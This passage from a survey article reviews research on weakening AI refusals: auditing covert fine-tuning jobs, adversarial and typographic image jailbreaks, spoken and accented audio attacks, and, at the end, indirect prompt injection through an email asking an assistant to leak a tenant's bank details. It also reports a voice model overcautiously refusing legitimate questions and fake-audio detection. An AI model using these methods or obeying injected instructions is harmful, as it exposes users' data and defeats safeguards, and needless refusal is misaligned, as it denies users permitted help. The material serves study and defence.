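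The auditor caught both covert cases by learning from the training file how to question the model. Egler and colleagues credit this to improvements in models since Halawi's team published its result in 2024, so here a more capable model helped the defender too. The auditor often explained in its report what an attack was meant to do, which would help a person reviewing the alarm. The summary of the whole file let it find a small amount of harmful data in a large set, which it tended to miss when it sampled a few lines. It did worst on a job whose data gave no hint of the harm, and when it flagged that job, it was often because the wording of the requests seemed suspicious.

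The 56.2% figure is fragile, though. It is the best result at that false-alarm rate among the nine sets of tools for a single auditor. If the auditor can't run programs, detection drops to 4.2%, yet at a 5% false-alarm rate the two versions are almost level. A few very high scores for benign models probably account for most of the gap at 1%. The 1% rate is itself based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models, which is weak evidence that the rate would hold for the far more varied files that real customers upload.

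A steadier approach was to run ten audits and have another auditor read them, investigate further and give the final score. When the auditors could only inspect the training data and question the models, this approach flagged 49.4% of malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

Some of the high scores for benign models were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, although its answers were of little use. Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals, which a provider might well want to know about. However, the auditor gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. A determined auditor can also jailbreak an ordinary model and then wrongly attribute the harmful output to the customer's training.

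Cost is less of an obstacle. An audit limited to the data and questions took a few minutes and about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. This limited audit had the 20.3% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, and fuller versions cost more.

None of the eight attacks was designed to fool this auditor. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker could get past it, and the record of other defences against adaptive attackers suggests they are right. They also think the auditor could be improved, for example by letting it examine the model's internal activity. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) already uses probes of internal activity to detect one type of covert training.

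### When nearly every customer is honest

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of a provider's alarms can be false if malicious jobs are rare. Suppose customers submit 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious (an invented share, for illustration). At Egler's rates, the auditor catches about 56 of the malicious jobs and misses 44. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999. Only about 5% of the 1,055 alarms are correct.

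In general, if a share π of jobs is malicious, the auditor detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are right is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When malicious jobs are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends much more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Raising detection to 100%, with the same false-alarm rate, would increase that share only from 5% to 9%. Cutting false alarms to one in a thousand, with detection unchanged, would increase it to 36%. The share depends just as heavily on the assumed number of attackers. If 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs were malicious, about 36% of the original auditor's alarms would be correct.

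So the auditor is not accurate enough to block customers automatically, but it could still help human reviewers decide where to look. In the example, they would examine 1,055 jobs instead of 100,000, with about 50 times the proportion of malicious jobs. A second check with the same error rates, if its mistakes were independent of the first, would narrow these to about 32 malicious jobs and 10 honest ones, though the two checks together would miss about 68 of the 100 malicious jobs. Running the same audit twice would not work as well, because an auditor that misclassifies protein data once is likely to do so again.

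False alarms already annoy customers under the simpler checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes a model that failed the safety tests after training with the same data and settings that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. These accounts are one-sided and don't show how often such errors happen. Still, a business that has paid to prepare its data has good reason to resent an unexplained rejection, and a provider that wants to keep such customers will hesitate to make its filters stricter.

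### OpenAI's withdrawal and what remains available

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it stopped new jobs for customers who had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot create new jobs after 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models used in most of the early experiments. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including the versions customers have trained, shut down on 14 January 2027. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the last permitted day will run for about a week on the standard service.

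OpenAI gave no safety reason in its notice. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting them is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The closure is not evidence that OpenAI thought the service was impossible to secure.

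Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft was still publishing instructions for fine-tuning on Foundry that month. In February, before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft had extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Covert fine-tuning therefore remains a problem for several providers, and OpenAI's departure does not improve their checks.

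Providers' checks on fine-tuning don't cover open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and train them on their own computers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) pointed out in a January 2024 policy brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The provider of a closed model can at least inspect the training file, test the fine-tuned model and cancel the customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, so any protection must already be in the weights.

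*A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes the attacker this protection must stop. The attacker chooses the data, the training method and the number of updates, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent. This requires a low loss (prediction error) on harmful answers, L_h, without a rise in the loss on general tasks, L_c. A defence works if it keeps L_h high, or if it makes L_c rise whenever L_h falls.

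*TamperBench* includes defences of both types. One, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's training during the model's safety training, and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe after the simulated attack. Another, SDD, trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who trains this away also damages the model's general ability. But a simulated attack covers a limited number of training steps, and nobody can stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights from training for longer. *A Few Steps Further* argues that such defences erode as training continues.

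## Image inputs

Unlike the fine-tuning attacks, an image attack needs no training job. The user only has to attach a picture to a message, so pictures are an easy way to test whether refusals depend on how a request reaches the model.

### How a model reads a picture

A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it uses in all later calculations. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, must convert images into the same form. The open models that researchers have studied most do this with two extra parts. A vision encoder E turns the image x into lists of numbers, and a connector C converts these into lists of the same length as token embeddings. The language model receives C(E(x)) alongside the embedded text and processes both in the same way. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023,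 an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much space as 32 tokens.

MiniGPT-4's developers added these parts to a finished chat model, Vicuna, without changing it. Vicuna had learned to refuse from text alone, so its training did not cover requests that arrive partly as C(E(x)), and the connector can produce lists of numbers that match no word in the table. Other developers train the language model further together with the connector, which carries the same risk as any fine-tuning. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, note that building a vision-language model can accidentally remove its safety training.

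The encoder is also a weakness, because developers often take it from earlier work on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that it then inherits the flaws of the older image models.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Researchers had known about those flaws for a decade before chat models could accept images. In 2013 and 2014 they showed that small changes to a picture, often too small to notice, could make an image classifier give it almost any label they chose. An input altered to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Years of work on defences did not solve the problem, but an attack usually produced only a wrong label. In a chat model, the same kind of error can affect everything the model writes.

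Pixels suit this kind of attack because their values change in fine steps. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate, for every pixel at once, how making it slightly brighter would change the probability of a given answer. An attacker can't move a token slightly from "refund" towards "poison", so a search through text has to swap whole tokens and check the effect.

There are also far more possible images than possible texts. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated that a picture for MiniGPT-4, which takes up 32 tokens, can take about 10^362,507 forms. A text of the same length, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, can take at most 10^128. The size of the image space would make a blind search hopeless, but it helps a guided search over pixels, because with 150,528 adjustable values there is usually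 some small change left that brings the model closer to the answer the attacker wants.

### Image attacks succeeded where text attacks failed

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested both text and image inputs in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They began with two published text attacks, each allowed to change up to 30 tokens, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The better attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no refusal training, but neither succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna.

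The low success rate on Vicuna could mean that its training had made it robust or that the attacks were poor. To find out, Carlini's team used brute-force search on GPT-2 to build test cases known to have a working input, then ran the same attacks on them. The better attack found a working input in only 11% of the cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks failed in most cases where a working input was known to exist, their low success rate on Vicuna was weak evidence that the model was robust.

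Carlini and colleagues used small changes to images to make four open vision-language models produce toxic phrases, and succeeded every time. LLaVA needed changes only a fifth to a third as large as the other models did, so the details of a model's design matter. The test was narrow, because producing a toxic phrase is much less serious than giving dangerous help. It showed that an image could control the models' output, but the models were too weak to be of much use to a criminal. When the attacked models did answer a request about a serious crime, their advice was poor.

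They also conjectured that sequences of ordinary text tokens could make a language model misbehave if someone found a better way to search for them. The image attacks had already proved that some embeddings do this.

Xiangyu Qi, who also led the 2023 fine-tuning study, and colleagues tested how broadly one altered image would affect a model's answers. They optimised the image only to make hateful sentences more likely, then showed it to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions of several kinds. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged them by hand. For comparison, they optimised a piece of text that took up as many tokens as the image. The table gives the share of answers that complied with the instructions.

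| Kind of request | Ordinary image | Altered image | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image weakened refusals on subjects well beyond the one it had been optimised for. The altered text was less effective in every comparison, although finding it took about 12 times as much computation. Qi's team did not claim that images would always work better, since better methods of searching for text might produce equally effective attacks.

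MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it already complied with half of the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture. The version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 is a better test, since the researchers considered Llama 2 the most carefully aligned open language model of the time. On a separate set of 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the attack raised this model's share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3%.

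Qi and colleagues weakened the attack by adding random noise to each altered image and having an image generator redraw it, which tends to remove fine changes. In nine of twelve settings, this defence brought MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic answers to within five percentage points of its rate without an attack. However, nobody had designed an image to withstand the defence, and the researchers expected that a careful attacker might be able to.

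### Do altered images work on closed models?

These attacks required the target's weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT, Claude or Gemini. An attacker could still prepare an image on an open model and hope that it also worked on a closed one. There was good reason to expect this, since images altered to fool one classifier often fool others, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues had used open models to find strings of text that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Their result also bore out Carlini's conjecture.

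Schaeffer and colleagues tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open vision-language models. An image always jailbroke the model it was prepared on, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training, but it had almost no effect on other models. An image prepared on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and no others.

Schaeffer's team got partial transfer only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same parts and differed only in some extra training data, an image prepared on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. When the team used eight models closely related to the target, they came near the maximum score. They reported that they had tried hard to achieve transfer and largely failed, but explicitly did not claim it was impossible.

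Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w converts that representation into an output. A second model can compute exactly the same function while representing everything differently inside, for example with all its internal directions rotated by a matrix Q and its own w rotated to match. Any change to x then affects both models equally. But a change δ made to the internal representation moves the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first model, the effect on the second is on average only about √(2/πH) times as large. With H = 4,096, a common size for a small language model, that is just over 1%, and it is as likely to push the output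 the wrong way as the right way.

According to Gupta and colleagues, text attacks can transfer between models because models trained on similar text learn to respond to it in similar ways, while image attacks transfer less easily because each model's connector translates pictures into embeddings in its own way. In their tests, text attacks prepared on two vision-language models worked on 14 others at rates from 0 to 100%, while altered images worked only between models whose internal representations were already closely aligned. Similarly, Schaeffer's team had earlier found that image attacks did not transfer at all between two models that started from identical parts but differed in whether the connector was first trained on its own.

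The division is less clean for real pictures than in the equation, because pixels, too, are an input that every model shares. The failure to transfer may reflect the methods of 2024 as much as the models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports altered images that transferred to models that were not used to make them.

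For now, keeping a model's weights secret seems to partially protect it against altered images. The amount of protection probably depends on how closely an attacker can imitate the model. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public vision-language model and keeps the result private may be less safe than it thinks, because the public original is very similar to the private version.

### Pictures the model can simply read

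An attacker without access to the weights can more simply put the harmful part of a request in plain view in the picture, as written words or as a scene that gives an innocent-looking question a harmful meaning. A filter that checks only the typed message misses it. Most of the recent results on closed models use this method because it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Text aimed at agents in web pages and screenshots is a separate problem, because a third party writes it.

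Attaching a picture does not by itself seem to weaken refusals. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (October 2026), Chen, Dawoud and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of them as plain text and with none when the researchers attached a harmless, unrelated image. It complied with 28.4% when they used images from one published attack. Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

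Protection varied widely by model and attack. Across five published methods, the success rate per request ranged from 0 to 83% on GPT-4o, from 0 to 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 29 to 96% on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The oldest method, from 2023, hardly ever worked on the two closed models but succeeded 73% of the time on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open model that reasons before it answers. A developer who tested only against that method would be badly misled about the other four.

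Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which properties make an attack image effective. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) had already linked success to how much harmful content an image contains and how closely it relates to the request. But attack images differ in many ways at once, so Chen and colleagues kept the harmful instruction identical and tried to change one measured property at a time.

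Replacing images related to the request with comparable unrelated ones lowered the attack's success rate by about 12 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, but had no statistically significant effect on the other four models. The number of distinct regions in the image made no detectable difference. Simple measures of how much detail an image contains did not reliably distinguish the parts of an attack image from ordinary photographs, so a filter built on them would probably fail. An incidental difference in layout between two versions of an image was associated with a 19-point gap in success rate on Gemma, which was larger than the effect of relatedness on Qwen.

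Even these figures depend on the judge, a version of GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rates it reported differed from another judge's by up to 18 points. The study offers little that defenders could use to build an image filter, and it is a good reason to distrust confident explanations of why a particular kind of picture works.

### Are current models less safe with images than with text?

A fair comparison requires presenting the same request as text and as an image. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested matched text and image versions of several attacks on six models that were current in early 2026. Three models judged the answers by majority vote, and two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the six tested. For one matched pair of attacks, the table shows the share of requests that succeeded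 on a single attempt and the share that succeeded at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Text, one attempt | Image, one attempt | Text, best of five | Image, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 62.9% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
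| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Azulay and colleagues lead with the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, 40.9% with images against 10.7% with text, and conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to images. Haiku's gap is large even with a single attempt, but it is the exception in this table. Across the 23 comparisons they report between an image attack and its text counterpart on the same model, the image did better in 11 and the text in 12, counting the best of five attempts.

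The gap between image and text attacks also varies with the type of image and attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no gap in the table, but two other kinds of image had attack success rates of 45.6% and 48.6% against it, compared with 19.0% for the matching text. For one kind of attack, text succeeded more often than images on all five models with both results, by 11 to 26 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the models misunderstanding the images more often. If they are right, some of the apparent safety with images is due to incompetence, as it was for some of the fine-tuned web agents, and it will shrink as models get better at interpreting images.

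For the models of 2026, how reliably a model refuses a request in text is a poor guide to how it will respond to an image version. It may refuse the image version more or less reliably, so images are not always less safe than text. The unpredictability is still a problem for anyone who tests mostly in text.

Images can also supply meaning that the typed question lacks. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November on 375 pairs of an image and a question, in which the question never stated the harmful aim. The models gave harmful help in between 45.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 72.3% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 54.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 66.7%. The pairs cover only 75 scenes, each in five artistic styles. An answer could count as a successful attack with a harmfulness score of only 3 out of 10 if it was also relevant and detailed enough, so the rates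 would probably be lower under a stricter standard.

In a related test on Qwen3-VL-8B, the typed questions succeeded 6.8% of the time alone and 88.0% of the time with their images. The typed part of such a request therefore gives a filter little information. The result does not show that the model would have refused the same content in words, because the questions made little sense without the images.

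### What filters caught

Wu and colleagues ran existing filters on the same model's inputs. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful text, flagged none of the typed questions. ShieldGemma 2, a Google model that checks images, flagged 21.8% of the pictures. Each filter checked only half of the request, and often neither half was objectionable on its own.

Checking the model's answer looks more promising, since the model replies in text whatever form the request takes. Azulay's team ran the models' responses through a small filter for harmful text. It flagged most of the harmful answers to one of their image attacks and rarely flagged refusals. They did not report testing it against an attacker who also tried to evade it.

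Some vision-language models can answer with coordinates that mark where something is in a picture, rather than with sentences. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared this task with ordinary questions about images on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In all three sets of harmful requests, every model refused less often when asked to locate something than when asked a question. A reply of four numbers would also contain little that a filter trained on harmful prose could use to detect harm.

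## Audio and voice inputs

Attackers can adjust a recording in tiny steps, as they can a picture. Researchers attacked speech recognition programs this way years before chat models could take sound as input.

### Commands that listeners missed

Phones and smart speakers were the first targets, because they act on whatever words the speech recogniser transcribes. *Did you hear that?* (2018) distinguishes several kinds of attack that existed by January 2018. Some used commands outside the range of human hearing, and others used commands that were audible but unintelligible, so people took them for noise. In a true adversarial example, a person hears something harmless and the recogniser transcribes something else. *CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in songs, and none of its more than 200 listeners identified them. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*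 (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues successfully attacked all 12 models they tested, seven of them proprietary.

Listeners may understand hidden commands more often than first reported. An earlier study reported that 0% of its subjects understood one type of hidden command, but *Can you hear me now?* (2020) re-examined that type and argued that a more sensitive test can reveal understanding the original test missed. Still, an attack in someone's kitchen only needs a command that nobody notices, which is easier to make than one that nobody could understand.

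These speech recognisers had no refusals to bypass, and the victim was the device's owner, as in a prompt injection. Once chat models accepted speech, researchers mostly studied users who try to jailbreak the model, and whether a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same words when spoken.

### With and without a transcript

Whether chat safeguards still work with voice depends partly on how the system handles sound. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, in which one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The language model received ordinary text, so refusal training and text filters worked as they did in chat, apart from transcription errors. But the conversation was slow, and transcription lost the speaker's tone.

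GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in and produces sound with a single neural network, so it doesn't need a transcript. Text filters can't check the conversation unless the provider transcribes it separately. Even a perfect transcript leaves out the speaker's voice, tone and background sounds, which the model also receives.

### How OpenAI carried its safeguards over to speech

OpenAI transcribed speech separately and ran its existing text filter over the transcripts of both sides of the conversation, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It also reported that the refusals GPT-4o had learned in text carried over well to speech. It tested this by converting its text safety tests into synthetic speech and scoring transcripts of the spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio tests. An appendix describes the method in the same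 words but gives 99% and 100%, so the exact rates are unclear, though the gap between text and audio is small in both sets of figures.

OpenAI also found no difference in safety behaviour between its own preset voices and 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. It acknowledged that synthetic speech may not represent real users, who speak with different intonation, in noisy rooms and over other people. In testing, it saw anecdotal evidence that safeguards weakened with poor-quality audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions, but it gave no figures. It said that defences against this group of problems were undeveloped or unfinished.

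Some risks had no equivalent in text, and there OpenAI limited what the voice feature could do at launch:

- The model could use only preset voices. In rare cases during testing it had started to imitate the user's voice, so a separate classifier cut off the output if the voice changed. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests.
- OpenAI trained the model not to identify people by their voices. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%.
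- During the first limited release, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all, and filters blocked any output containing music.
- A filter blocked requests for erotic or violent speech, which OpenAI thought might be more harmful aloud than in writing.

These limits also blocked some legitimate uses. The deployed model still wrongly refused 17% of the speaker questions it should have answered, such as who first said a famous line, and the voice classifier ended more non-English conversations than it needed to. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model refused almost every request to judge whether a recording was fake. It scored 1.57% on one such test and zero on two others, probably because OpenAI had trained it to decline these requests. Those refusals look like a mistake, because detecting fake audio is a defensive task.

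### Spoken requests in independent tests

Researchers have studied audio attacks much less than visual ones. Of the 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues catalogued in detail, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio.

*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) reported that the model refused plain harmful requests read aloud, and that text jailbreaks worked slightly less often when spoken. These early results seemed to support OpenAI, but the researchers could run only a few tests, through the phone app, in June 2024. OpenAI had not yet released the single-model voice feature to the public, so the tests probably used the older system, which transcribed speech first.

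In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, with 350 harmful questions and five models. Each spoken question came with a short written instruction. To separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of speech, they also tested typed questions with nearly the same instruction. The table shows the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

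| Model | Typed question | Typed, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The paper's main figure, an average of 69% for the four open models, comes from the last column. The average is 51% when counted per attempt. The SALMONN results provide little evidence about speech, since the developers built these models on Vicuna models that Yang and colleagues don't regard as safety-trained, and the written instruction had more effect than the voice did.

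The two Qwen models do show a large gap, and testing them with both typed and spoken questions helps explain it. Both were built from a text model that gave harmful answers to 21.8% of the typed questions with the instruction. The audio models' rate on spoken questions was on average 45 percentage points higher. About 14 of those points also appeared with typed questions, so they came from the further training that added sound. That training weakened refusals, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. The other 31 points appeared only with spoken questions. Inside Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless typed questions produced clearly separate patterns of activity, but the patterns for spoken questions were mixed together, which would make it harder for the model to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones.

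Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better on undisguised questions. Yang's team suggest that this is because Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start and added a safety filter, but they could not check either explanation. A jailbreak they designed for speech still succeeded against it 70.7% of the time.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) presents the same requests as text, images, speech and combinations of these. In one example, the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused a typed request. When part of the request was in an image, it began to answer but avoided anything harmful. When the request combined an image with speech, it complied fully. A single example can't show how common this is, or whether the speech or the combination was responsible. In other cases in the benchmark, a model appeared safe only because it misunderstood the request, as may also have happened with some images.

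### Languages and accents

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) took 520 harmful requests in English, translated them into five other languages, and tested them as text and as clear synthetic speech. They chose five open models that had refused nearly everything on an earlier benchmark. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, averaged over the models.

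| Language | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Italian | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Portuguese | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| German | 3.9% | 12.3% |

Across all six languages tested in the paper, including French, spoken attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.9% for text. In English there was no gap. According to the abstract, speech in several languages succeeded 3.1 times as often as text, but that ratio is for German alone.

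Accents mattered less than the study's title suggests. The models gave unsafe answers 2.5% of the time to English spoken by synthetic voices trained on real accents, such as Kenyan or Singaporean, close to the 2.0% for American English. The rate rose to 11.4% when voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, read the English text. Few people talk like that, so the higher rate may reflect the unusual synthetic sound more than how the models treat people with accents.

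Both studies tested Qwen2-Audio and used the same automated judge. The model gave harmful answers in 28.1% of spoken attempts in Yang's tests and about 1.9% in Roh's English tests. The teams used different requests, and Yang's team added a written instruction. The rate of harmful answers to spoken requests evidently depends at least as much on choices like these as on the model.

### Speech in current models

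*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested models on openly harmful requests in English and Chinese. The models received the requests as text, as clear speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. The table shows how often they refused or redirected the user to safe help. GPT-4o Audio did not accept the text versions as input.

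| Model | English text | English, clear speech | English, varied speech | Chinese text | Chinese, varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o Audio | – | 97.0% | 97.3% | – | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
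| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

For plain requests in English, the gap between speech and text has nearly disappeared, and Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often than typed ones. In Chinese, Gemini 3 Flash still did about four points worse with varied speech. The gap is much smaller in Qwen3-Omni than it was in the Qwen models of 2024, and developers' work over those two years probably explains some of the change. Part of it may come from the tests, since Roh's team found no English gap in models of the older generation either.

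Jailbreaks often succeeded both as text and as speech. In English, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of single-message jailbreaks as text and 47.7% as speech, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% and 63.3%. Gemini 3 Pro refused only about one in ten multi-message attacks in either form. Other studies also disagree about whether text or speech is more vulnerable. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded about ten percentage points more often with audio than with text, and found the reverse on Qwen2.5-Omni. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found small differences, with Microsoft's Phi-4 more toxic in reply to audio and Qwen2 more toxic in reply to text. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that weaknesses found in text generally carry over to speech, so better refusals in text may help with speech too.

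Other safeguards carried over to speech less well than refusals. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save passwords, account numbers and similar secrets, and counted any answer that contained the secret as a leak. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 23.9% of the secrets in text and 77.7% in clear speech. The open models leaked slightly less in speech than in text, although most leaked more than 60% in both. The standard is strict, since a user who dictates an account number may well want to hear it read back, but that doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro leaked so much less in text.

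Some of the risk is in the sound alone. In another test, the speaker was a child and the words were harmless, such as a question about how to use a power drill, so a filter that checks only transcripts would have nothing to flag. GPT-4o Audio answered every such request as if an adult had asked. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the child and added a warning or declined in 39.5% of cases, and in 85.0% when the researchers wrote in the text that the speaker was a child. When asked only whether the voice was a child's or an adult's, it was right 83.1% of the time. Gemini could usually recognize a child's voice and usually adjusted its response when told the speaker was a child, but it often failed to adjust based on the voice alone.

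Developers have published little evidence of how their newest voice products compare with text. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. Until July 2026, its voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. Its replacement, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time. It passes harder tasks to OpenAI's latest text models, which apply their own safeguards. Automated checks monitor the conversation live and can steer the answer, interrupt it or end the call.

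OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over the old voice mode. The score for handling requests about illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.97 on difficult recordings from real users, and from 0.63 to 0.97 on synthetic ones. OpenAI built the first set around cases that the old model had handled badly and aimed the second at its likely weak points, so the comparison favours the new model. Even so, 0.97 is a good score on hard cases. The card doesn't give a text model's score on the same requests. In September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. Its announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), gives results for interruptions, response times and customer-service tasks but none for safety.

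## Instructions hidden in documents, emails and tool results

The person who attacks a model with a picture or a recording is usually its user. Retrieval and tools let other people attack it too. With retrieval, software searches the web or a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Whatever a tool returns is also added. Strangers write much of this text, which makes prompt injection possible.

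### An assistant that reads the post

Suppose Dana, who manages rented flats, has an assistant that can read her email, search her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the emails that came in overnight. The software fetches twelve and places them after the developer's standing instructions and Dana's request. Eleven are ordinary, but in the twelfth a stranger asks the assistant for a tenant's bank details.

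The assistant should report that sentence in its summary or ignore it. Instead, it may search Dana's files and make a tool call that sends the details. The email program carries out the call because it comes from Dana's assistant with Dana's permissions. The stranger had no access to her files or the assistant and needed only her email address.

A rule against acting on anything in an email would stop this, but it would make the assistant much less useful. If Dana has told the assistant to deal with routine requests and a tenant emails to ask for another copy of the lease, the assistant should send it. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction in an email depends on who wrote it and what Dana wants, and the model has to infer both from text that a stranger may have written.

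### The first demonstrations

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first it mostly meant text that users typed to override an application's instructions or make the model reveal them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone who never uses the application could also leave such text where the model is likely to read it. They called this indirect prompt injection, though "prompt injection" now often covers both.

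The researchers built test applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, gave them access to search, email, an address book and stored notes, and ran them on prepared content. They also tested two real products: Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search chatbot based on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

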